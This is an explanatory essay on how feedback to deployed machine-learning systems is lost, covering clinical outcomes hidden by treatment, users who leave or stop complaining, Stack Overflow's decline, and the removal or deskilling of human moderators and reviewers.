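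An ordinary accuracy check would make matters worse. Half of the warnings would come true if doctors didn't act on them, but because doctors do, only a tenth come true. A hospital that retrains its model whenever measured accuracy falls would therefore retrain it when it was working well.

Real loops are weaker than this, because doctors ignore some warnings and treatments often fail. George Adam and three colleagues described the danger in the 2020 paper *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*.

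A record of which warnings doctors acted on would help the imaginary hospital estimate the risk. If doctors had acted on 70% of the warnings, 60 flagged patients would have gone without early treatment, and about 30 of them would have deteriorated, which gives the correct risk of 50%. This works only if doctors chose whom to treat more or less at random. They are more likely to skip patients who look well, which would make the estimate too low. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the hospital has no untreated ones to compare them with, and it would have to withhold some warnings at random. That might be acceptable while nobody knows whether the model helps, but it would be hard to justify once the model is known to help.

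### Patients whose outcomes nobody can observe

Many people who survive a cardiac arrest reach hospital in a coma. If doctors and the family decide to stop life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one American hospital. The outcome under continued treatment is unknown for 1,429 of them, 867 because life support was stopped and 562 because of organ failure or another arrest.

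If developers count every death after doctors stopped treatment as a failure to recover, the model largely learns when doctors stopped treatment in the past. Other doctors may then stop treatment because the model predicts a low chance of recovery, and the resulting deaths seem to confirm the predictions. Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five experts per patient of the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Most of these estimates were 1% or lower.

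The table compares three of their models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

| Training data | ROC-AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only (neural network) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Known outcomes and expert averages (boosted trees) | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
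| Known outcomes, with a strong pull towards expert estimates (neural network) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three models rank the patients with known outcomes about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at ROC-AUC would miss large differences in their predictions. The model trained only on known outcomes gives patients with unknown outcomes far higher chances of recovery than the experts do. The model that follows the experts most closely is much too pessimistic about patients with known outcomes, 68% of whom recovered. Its Brier score for them is 0.407, far worse than the score of about 0.22 from predicting 68% for each of them.

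The experts are probably closer to the truth than the model about the patients with unknown outcomes. Two-thirds of that group were in a coma with loss of brainstem reflexes, compared with 9% of the patients who recovered, so a model trained without them is likely to be too optimistic. But the experts may share the pessimism that led other doctors to end treatment. Asking more experts would make the average estimate more precise without showing whether it was right.

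## When users stop responding or leave

Chatbot users can withhold feedback by no longer commenting on answers or no longer using the chatbot, whereas loan applicants can't choose whether a bank learns how they would have repaid. If errors make users stop, the lost feedback could lead to more errors, which could make more users stop. How serious this is depends on how people react to errors and how much the model degrades without feedback from those who leave.

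### Exit, voice and silence

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how customers respond when a product gets worse. They can stop buying it, which Hirschman calls exit, or complain to management or some other authority, which he calls voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to complain and less likely to leave. According to *Effective Voice* (2020), which applies Hirschman's ideas to online communities, people become more loyal when they find their complaints meaningful.

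Dissatisfied users of an AI system can also keep using it without complaining. An employee who gets a wrong answer from the help desk's chatbot could report it or stop using the chatbot, but she could also keep using it and quietly check its answers elsewhere. If enough people leave, the company will notice the drop in use, though it won't know the reason. It gets no such signal from users who stay and keep quiet, because they look the same as satisfied users.

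When users report fewer of a chatbot's errors, the company can miss a decline in quality. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a week and users report 10% of them, so the company gets 100 complaints. If the number of wrong answers doubles while the share that users report falls to 4%, the company gets 80 complaints and may think the chatbot has improved. When errors double, complaints fall only if the reporting rate drops by more than half.

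Hirschman worried most that the customers who care most about quality, and who would have complained the most, are often the first to leave. He thought that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the shippers with the strongest reasons to complain had switched to trucks. Beard, Macher and Mayo show in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* that more competition could in theory bring either more complaints or fewer, but their data on local telephone service largely support Hirschman. A programmer who writes precise bug reports may likewise be among the first to try a rival coding tool.

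When leaving is hard, users may protest instead. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts from the campaign to keep it, and points out that another model is not a real alternative for people who can't transfer their established ways of working. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) makes a similar argument about users who relied on ChatGPT for work or study, or who thought of their AI companion as inseparable from it. These users felt unable to leave, so they could only protest. But because they were defending a model they liked, their posts would have been of limited use for identifying its wrong answers.

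### A model of users leaving

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models what happens when errors drive people away. The main example is speech recognition. Developers usually train a recogniser to make as few errors as possible on average, so an accent with few speakers has little influence on the result. If those speakers get worse service and leave, they have even less influence on the next version.

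In each round, a group's size changes as follows:

next size = present size × r + b,

where r is the retention rate, the share of users who stay, and b is the number of new arrivals. Retention falls as the group's error rate e rises. The simplest case is r = 1 − e, so that an error rate of 20% makes 20% of users leave each round. The group then levels off at b/e users, the size at which departures equal arrivals. With 1,000 arrivals a round, that is 5,000 users at an error rate of 20% and 2,500 at 40%. The group can't vanish while people keep arriving, but it can become a tiny share of the total if another group grows.

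In an invented example, groups A and B each gain 1,000 users a month, and both have an error rate of 20% when they are the same size. Each percentage point of share a group has above half lowers its error rate by 0.6 points and raises the other group's by the same amount. If A starts with 5,500 users and B with 4,500, A has 55% of the users, so its error rate is 17% and B's is 23%. After a month in which 17% of A's users and 23% of B's leave, A has 5,500 × 0.83 + 1,000 = 5,565 users, and B has 4,500 × 0.77 + 1,000 = 4,465.

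| Month | Users in A | Error rate in A | Users in B | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,500 | 17.0% | 4,500 | 23.0% |
| 1 | 5,565 | 16.7% | 4,465 | 23.3% |
| 2 | 5,635 | 16.4% | 4,425 | 23.6% |
| 5 | 5,887 | 15.2% | 4,277 | 24.8% |
| 10 | 6,532 | 12.6% | 3,939 | 27.4% |
| 20 | 9,768 | 4.2% | 3,041 | 35.8% |

Over the same 20 months, the average error rate across all users falls from 19.7% to 11.7%. A company that tracked only the average would think its product was getting much better.

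This doesn't happen in every case. Let e now be the error rate when the groups are equal, and m the number of points by which an extra point of share lowers a group's error rate. Each month multiplies A's lead over B by

1 − e + m/2,

as long as both error rates stay between 0% and 100%. In the example, that is 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the lead grows by 10% a month. If m were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the lead would shrink by 10% a month and both groups would return to 5,000 users. The smaller group therefore shrinks when m is greater than 2e, and the balance is stable when m is less than 2e. Surprisingly, a higher error rate makes the balance more stable. When many users leave each month, recent arrivals make up more of both groups, and equal numbers arrive in each.

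Hashimoto and colleagues prove a more general result. For two equal groups, the balance is unstable if m exceeds 2(1 − r)/s, where s is how fast retention falls as the error rate rises. In some tasks, the balance is always unstable. Suppose half the users want the answer −1, the other half want 1, and the model must give everyone the same answer, chosen to minimize the average distance from what they want. As soon as one group is slightly larger, the best answer is exactly what that group wants, however patient the other group is.

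They also simulated two groups of 1,000 users, where a single rule would have worked well for both. Chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and training then favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from the smaller group.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) extends this model to a service that starts out nearly empty and in which a group's members become more likely to leave whenever its share falls. Once a group's share begins to fall, it keeps falling. Common fairness rules can fail to prevent this, or even speed it up. For example, if people leave a lender because of wrong decisions, approving the same share of applicants from both groups won't keep them. The rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave, which in this case is the rate of wrong decisions.

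As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose making large errors count for more in training. Their method ignores any loss below a cutoff and squares the excess above it. With a cutoff of 0.5, a loss of 0.6 counts as 0.01 and a loss of 0.9 counts as 0.16, or 16 times as much. Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, because a badly served group will have many large losses. In the simulation, accuracy stayed at about 80%, whereas with ordinary training, accuracy for the smaller group usually fell quickly after about 300 rounds. But a wrong label can also produce a large loss, so the method gives extra weight to mistakes in the data and to deliberate sabotage.

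To test the remedy on people, the researchers paid 1,000 participants to retype tweets with an autocomplete tool. Some got tweets in African-American English and others in standard American English. With the remedy, median satisfaction among those typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the tool rose from 70% to 85%. The results for standard American English got slightly worse. If those retention rates lasted, the group typing African-American English would level off at twice the size it would reach without the remedy. But participants only said whether they would keep using the tool, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from their answers, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone left.

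### How people react to errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known evidence that errors drive people away. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus. People who had seen the model's predictions, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did.

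This doesn't mean that people avoid algorithms in general. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and it criticises others for citing the 2015 paper as if it were about everyday use rather than the effect of seeing errors. A follow-up to the 2015 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly. This is encouraging for operators who want to keep receiving feedback, because they can record each adjustment as a correction.

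People can react only to errors they notice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants answered all 30 questions, then discussed five with a chatbot for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

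When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%. People stopped trusting the bad adviser only when they were told the correct answers, and few chatbot users have anyone to tell them. The questions were deliberately difficult, so users should be better at spotting bad advice on subjects they know well or where a wrong answer soon causes trouble, such as code that won't run.

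Even people who know about the errors often keep using chatbots. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, 49% said that invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. One participant had become suspicious but didn't use ChatGPT any less. Some participants hadn't known that chatbots invent things, and apparently lost trust when the researchers showed them an example during the survey. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examined reactions to several kinds of chatbot error. After an invented answer, about 18% of participants expressed distrust, 15% expected to change how they used AI, and 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes.

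Errors can drive users away, but the evidence on chatbots suggests that many users stay because they don't notice the errors or they put up with them. Some may thank the chatbot for failed work. The errors then persist, but this does not by itself cause new ones. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether those who stay gradually stop complaining.

### What happens when users withhold their data

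If users do withdraw, the harm to the model depends on how much its performance relied on their data. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) measured this for a film recommender. In a data strike, as the paper defines it, users delete their data but keep using the service, while in a boycott they also leave. The study was about protest, but the same calculation applies to people who withdraw because they are frustrated by errors.

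The researchers used a public collection of 1 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. The recommender predicts how a person would rate a film from patterns in everyone's ratings. For each simulation, the researchers picked a random group of users to be strikers, removed their ratings, trained the recommender on the rest and tested it on ratings not used in training. They tried 16 group sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users, and repeated each one 250 times. Strikers still got recommendations, based only on each film's average rating.

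Their measure, surfaced hits, counts a film as a hit if the user gave it at least four stars. Suppose the test ratings include ten films from one user, six of which are hits. The recommender ranks the ten films, and if five of its top six are hits, it has surfaced five out of six. The overall score is the number of hits surfaced for all users out of all their hits. Someone who boycotts the service counts as having no surfaced hits, but her hits stay in the total, so the measure includes the value lost when people leave.

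With everyone's data, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits. A strike by 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%, and a boycott by 30% lowered it to 53.9%. Nearly all of the boycott's damage came from the users' absence, which would by itself lower the figure to about 54.2%. Worse recommendations for those who stayed account for only about 0.3 points.

Recommending films by average rating alone would score about 76.0%, so a strike that lowered the score by 0.7 points removed half of what personal recommendations add. Vincent and colleagues argue that this small margin can be worth a lot of money, and cite an estimate of $1 billion for Netflix. When 37.5% of users went on strike, the recommender did no better than a simple method from 1999 that had everyone's data, though on this measure the 1999 method was less than 1.4 points behind even before the strike.

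Strikers lose because the recommender no longer knows what they like. Non-strikers lose because it has fewer people with similar tastes to learn from. The second effect is much weaker in a bigger system, as the simulations with 20 million ratings showed:

| Effect of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personal recommendations lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
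| Benefit of personal recommendations lost, non-strikers | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger system, the people who stayed were hardly affected. A strike by 77% of users would have hurt them as much as a 30% strike hurt those who stayed in the smaller one. Large datasets contain many people with similar tastes, so the remaining users' data can mostly replace what is missing. This is good evidence that a popular system won't quickly spiral downwards once some of its users stop responding.

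The exception is a group with unusual tastes. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, surfaced hits fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. When half of the users under 18 went on strike, the fall was about nine times as large for other under-18s as for everyone else. Hashimoto and colleagues' model depends on this effect, in which losing some members of a group makes the system worse for the rest. But a strike by half of the artists slightly improved recommendations for other artists, and the overall link between unusual tastes and harm to similar users depended heavily on a few groups.

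Withholding only some of one's data may do no harm. Vincent and colleagues cite earlier research by Wen and others in which users could remove some of their history and get recommendations that were just as good or better. Old ratings may reflect tastes a person no longer has, and many of the others give the recommender no new information. If everyone removed such ratings, the system might improve.

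The simulations also assume that people who leave delete their data, which few do. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study of former users of the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their account or remove their data. A company can keep training its model on the data former users left behind. It loses only their future feedback, and the harm from that depends on how fast the world changes.

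Besides withholding data, users can act collectively by giving their data to a competitor, which Vincent and Hecht simulated in a later paper, *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"*. In some cases, a small competitor with data from 20% of the users got 80% of the way to the original company's best performance. Users who leave can therefore move feedback from one system to another without reducing the total.

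Users can also coordinate to improve a system. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a recommender that has learned too little about a minority's tastes and shows its members whatever is popular. If enough users from the majority deliberately interact with something the minority likes, recommendations for the minority improve, and under common assumptions the platform benefits too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) proposes similar tactics to help emerging musicians on streaming services. Fedorova and colleagues also surveyed 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. This makes feedback harder to interpret, because a like may reflect what a user wants others to see rather than what they want to see.

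### The decline of Stack Overflow

Users can also stop giving feedback because an AI system works well. Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, vote on the answers and point out mistakes. For years it was a valuable source of training data for language models because it contained both what people wrote about code and what other experts thought of it. Any developer could learn from this feedback.

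ChatGPT gave programmers another place to ask questions, and the number of public questions and answers on Stack Overflow has fallen since its release. Every AI developer that trained models on the site therefore loses corrections, even if its own chatbot drew no users away.

One reply is that the feedback has only moved. A programmer who would once have posted an error message on Stack Overflow now pastes it into a chatbot, and tells the chatbot if the suggested fix fails. The company that runs the chatbot gets her question, code and complaint, plus the test results if its tool can run the code. Far more people do this than ever posted on Stack Overflow. For the largest AI companies, these conversations may well be a better source of correction than the one they lost, at least for code, where a failure is often obvious.

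But private chats lack some of what made the website useful. On Stack Overflow, an expert could correct a wrong answer years later, but in a chat, only the person who asked sees the answer, and she often asked because she didn't know it. If the code runs but has a security flaw, she probably won't notice. If she later works out the right answer, she has little reason to tell the chatbot.

The chats also belong to the AI companies. Suppose a new version of a popular programming library renames a function, and chatbots keep suggesting the old name. One Stack Overflow post could have corrected every company's next model. Now each company has to find the mistake in its own users' complaints, and a company with few users may not find it at all.

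## When human reviewers are removed or lose their skill

Unlike users, who can stop giving feedback whenever they like, reviewers give it as part of their job. A company loses their feedback when it dismisses them, or when they stay but gradually stop noticing the model's mistakes. Social media companies have some of the best records of the effects of losing this feedback. They employ thousands of reviewers, called moderators, to decide whether posts break the rules, and the companies publish how many posts they remove and restore.

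### Platforms without moderators

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube and Facebook sent their moderators home. YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and moderators decide whether they do. In a normal quarter, moderators clear millions of these videos. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the moderators' decisions as both training data and a check on the software.

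With few moderators left, YouTube let its software remove more videos by itself and accepted more mistakes, rather than remove only what the moderators had time to check. Removals rose from six million in the first quarter (BBC, *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*) to about 11.4 million in the second (International Business Times, *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*). YouTube kept its appeals process open and assigned extra staff to it. Appeals rose from 166,000 to over 325,000, and reinstated videos from 41,000 to over 160,000.

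Video makers appealed just under 3% of removals in each quarter, but YouTube reinstated 25% of the appealed videos in the first quarter and 50% in the second. The total number of wrong removals is unknown. If staff ruled correctly on the appeals, at least 1.4% of the 11.4 million removals in the second quarter were mistakes. The share would be about half if the appealed removals were typical, but people who know they broke the rules seldom appeal, so it was probably far lower.

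Appeals also recovered only a small part of the lost feedback. Moderators used to correct the software millions of times a quarter before videos were removed, while appeals after removal supplied about 160,000 corrections.

Instagram, which Facebook owns, recorded no appeals in the second quarter. The digital-rights group EFF compared what happened to posts that Instagram and Facebook had removed as terrorist content.

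| | Quarter of 2020 | Removed | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all videos | First | 6 million | 166,000 | 41,000 |
| | Second | 11.4 million | over 325,000 | over 160,000 |
| Instagram, terrorism | First | 440,600 | 8,100 | 690 |
| | Second | 388,800 | 0 | 70 |
| Facebook, terrorism | First | 6.3 million | 180,100 | 199,200 |
| | Second | 8.7 million | very few | 533,000 |

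Anyone who looked only at the last column might think that YouTube's software had become four times worse and Instagram's ten times better. But the number of restored posts depends on three things:

restored = removed × share removed wrongly × share of wrong removals that get reversed.

Instagram removed only 12% fewer posts in this category, so either the share of removals that were mistakes or the share of mistakes that were reversed must have fallen steeply. The share of mistakes that were reversed certainly fell, because appeals had led to 500 of the 690 restorations and there were no more appeals. Nothing suggests that the software made fewer mistakes while fewer people were checking it. If both shares had stayed the same, Instagram would have restored about 610 posts, some 540 more than the 70 it did restore. The drop was even steeper for posts removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation.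 According to EFF, Instagram restored 16,200 of these posts after appeals in the first quarter and restored 10 in the second, although removals had only halved.

Facebook is a counterexample, since it restored 533,000 posts in the terrorism category without a formal appeal. EFF attributes this to appeals still being available there, but Facebook gave a different explanation. In the company's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), vice president Guy Rosen says that Facebook couldn't always offer appeals but still let people say they disagreed with a removal. Staff looked at these responses in aggregate, restored posts where they found a problem, and counted those posts as restored without an appeal.

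Reading complaints in aggregate may also explain how a smaller staff restored more posts than before. If the software wrongly removes thousands of copies of the same news clip, one decision can restore them all. This works less well for a mistake that affects one person, such as the removal of a witness's only video of a war crime. It also doesn't explain why Instagram restored so few posts.

The missing moderators also caused errors in the other direction. Rosen (2020) writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook relies on people both to review posts about suicide and self-injury and to improve the software that finds them. With fewer reviewers, Instagram acted on 275,000 such posts in the second quarter, down from 1.3 million, according to Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020). People normally check samples of what users see so that Facebook can estimate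 how many violations it misses. That spring Facebook prioritized removing posts over making these estimates, and it published none for violent content or nudity.

Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice As Many Videos Between April and June* reports that YouTube had moderators deciding on removals again by September. The episode was too short to show a model getting worse for lack of feedback, and YouTube's extra mistakes came mostly from its decision to remove more doubtful videos. But the number of mistakes people corrected changed within weeks, and Instagram's published figures made the loss of corrections look like an improvement.

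### Meta replaces moderators with language models

Meta, formerly Facebook, is replacing moderators by choice. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would give more of the work to advanced AI systems and rely less on the outside firms that supply moderators. It promised to do this only where the new systems consistently beat its current methods. In an early test, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still evaluate the systems and make the highest-risk decisions, including those on appeals from users whose accounts were disabled.

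According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, language models have quickly taken over about half of the requests for human review at Meta, and the company wants them to handle over 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta says that in its tests since March, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

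Some Meta employees disagree. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that they told The Guardian in November that teams had been cut by half or two-thirds, and that the software often misreads context, especially outside English. They also said it is now much harder to reach someone who can restore a post or account the software has deleted.

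Meta's figure and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. For example, human reviewers who got 10% of decisions wrong would make 900 mistakes in 9,000 decisions in widely used languages and 100 in 1,000 decisions in smaller ones. If a model made 675 and 195 mistakes on the same decisions, the total would fall by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, but mistakes in the smaller languages would almost double. According to Infobae, the published accounts of Meta's tests don't include which languages were covered or what counted as a mistake.

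The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on people who lost their accounts. One of them, Camille Hanson, taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her that she couldn't request another review. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so these bans are not evidence against its newer language models. They suggest that a wrong ban can be hard to reverse, whatever caused it. Athenia Rodney, whose accounts hackers had seized, sent identity documents and complained to a regulator, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

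The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, heard similar complaints. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that the Board received over 750 public comments on a case about account bans, many from users who thought no person had considered their appeal. They may have been wrong, since they couldn't see who or what had decided. But a user who believes nobody reads appeals has little reason to write one, and each user who gives up lowers the count of disputed decisions without making the decisions any better.

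Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 cases on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 514 in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae. These counts don't measure an error rate, which would require the total number of decisions. Some of the recorded decisions may also have been right, others may not have involved AI, and the count depends on how many people have heard of the group. Across all platforms, someone reported an appeal in 296 of the group's cases, but the group could document a reply to only 98 of them.

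### Who measures the errors

Meta's best evidence on wrong removals comes from human review. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes what is essentially a random audit, in which staff label samples of removed posts to estimate the share of removals that were right. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put this share at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Wrong removals therefore don't seem to have become more common while language models took over much of the work, and on Instagram they may have become rarer.

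An average over all removals can still hide a decline in one area. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 200 million posts for spam, 92% of them correctly, and 8 million for violence and incitement. If the share of correct removals in the second group fell from 85% to 60%, Facebook would wrongly remove two million more posts, but the overall share would drop only from 91.7% to 90.8%. Meta's staff could see such a fall because the company measures each area separately for its internal count of mistakes, but outsiders who know only the overall figure could not.

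The samples of removed posts also contain no violations that the software missed. Meta estimates those through prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta has begun to use AI for this measurement as well, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes one such system, which draws a random sample of views each day, giving risky and widely seen posts a higher chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled posts, and weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. Developers check the model against a "gold set" of cases with trusted labels.

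Random sampling gives a fair estimate of what the model would find if it labelled everything, but it doesn't correct the model's labelling errors. If 0.10% of views are of content that breaks the rules and the model misses a third of those violations, the estimate will centre on about 0.07%, and a larger sample will only make that wrong figure more precise. The gold set can reveal the problem if someone keeps adding recent examples of the violations the model misses.

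Human labels can shift too. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that included nudity rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training for the people who label the samples. A company that measures with language models would face the same uncertainty about whether a change in its figures was real whenever it replaced one model with another.

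Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. If each reviewer misjudges 10% of posts at random, a model that learns what most of them would decide can be right more often than any one of them. But if they all make the same mistake, such as misreading a phrase in a dialect none of them speaks, the model learns it as the correct answer. If reviewers with the same training then test the model, they will mark that mistake as correct.

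Past decisions also become outdated, for example when a slogan takes on a new meaning. Thousands of moderators who deal with the slogan every day will produce thousands of fresh examples, but a company without them has to notice the change some other way. Meta addresses part of this problem by comparing each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment and monitoring it afterwards (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). A few experts may be enough for these checks, because the sample size needed for an audit hardly depends on how many decisions a system makes. It is unclear where the next experts will come from, since people have usually become experienced reviewers by doing the routine work that the models now do.

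### Reviewers who stop noticing

A company can also keep its reviewers and still lose much of their feedback to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. To measure this bias, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The suggested ratings were correct for the first ten X-rays and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

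This affects the records as well as the patients. Suppose a model misjudges 1,000 of 10,000 posts. Reviewers who don't see its verdicts would catch 800 of these mistakes, but reviewers who see the verdicts first catch 450. The company will then record an error rate of 4.5% instead of 8%, while the true rate is 10%. The other 550 mistakes go into the next training set with a person's approval. The company can't tell from these records whether the model has improved or its reviewers have become less careful.

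A simple precaution is to have reviewers judge some cases before they see the model's answer. It costs more time per case, which is why few operators would want to do it for everything. (Reviewers can also overrule a model that was right, so more human influence isn't always better.)

Reviewers may find mistakes harder to spot as the model gets better, because its mistakes become rarer. In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

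If reviewers of a model behave the same way, better models are still worth having. If the error rate fell from 10% to 1% while the share of errors missed rose from 16% to 30%, uncorrected mistakes would fall from 1.6% of all outputs to 0.3%. But if the model then declines, reviewers used to finding almost nothing may be slow to notice. To counter this problem, airport scanners occasionally add the image of a fake weapon to a bag, and a company could likewise mix known errors into its reviewers' cases.

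### Doctors who lose practice

Reviewers can lose skill as well as attention. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the doctors did without it.

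After AI was introduced, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is quite uncertain. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

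Loss of skill is only one possible reason for the drop in detection. Patients weren't assigned at random to the earlier or later period, and those who came later may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier, and doctors find less when they hurry. The study covers 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is less than they had found without help a few months earlier. That would be odd if only their unaided skill had changed.

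Even so, the result is worrying enough to justify repeating the study, ideally with some doctors randomly assigned to work without AI throughout. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill, and the doctors may have searched less carefully once they were used to the AI's marks, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Either explanation would matter for feedback, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma that the AI has also missed can't report the AI's mistake.

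### Sharing work with an expert who gets worse

Some systems decide case by case whether the model or a person should answer. The usual method assumes the person always performs equally well, which is often wrong. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, from November 2026, cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared about 83% of the healthy cases early in the morning and about 72% late in the morning.

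The ideal rule is to send a case to the expert whenever

probability that the expert is right now ≥ probability that the model is right.

If a model has an 85% chance of being right about an image, it should pass the image to an expert who is currently right 95% of the time. If the expert is tired two hours later and right only 70% of the time, the model should answer an identical image itself. The system therefore needs a running estimate of the expert's accuracy, which it bases on the time of day and whether the expert's recent answers were right.

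The researchers tested this with simulated experts, whose accuracy over 50 images followed that of three real people who had labelled images online. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images, and then their accuracy fell sharply. With the simulated version of this person, the usual method got 90.4% of the images right and the new one got 93.7%. The gains for the other two were about 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the real people's answers instead of simulating them gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

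Delaying feedback lowered accuracy very little in this experiment, because the system had learned in training when each expert tends to tire. When reports on the expert's answers arrived only every ten images, accuracy fell by at most 0.21 points, or about two extra mistakes per 1,000 images. With no reports, it fell by at most 0.36 points. In an unexpected slump that lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points, the reports improved the system's accuracy by up to 0.58 points, which is still modest. The experiment also assumes that somebody can check the expert's answers, which a company with few reviewers may not be able to arrange.

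The system can measure the expert's reliability only on the cases it passes to her. If her measured reliability falls, the system sends her fewer cases, and it may then have too little data to detect a recovery. The researchers suggest sending her an occasional case to check. Their simulated experts don't get worse from lack of practice, but real ones might, as the colonoscopy study suggests. In that case, sending an expert less work because she is out of practice would leave her with even less practice, and her decline would reinforce itself. No experiment described here has observed this whole loop.

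### Ratings that are human in name only

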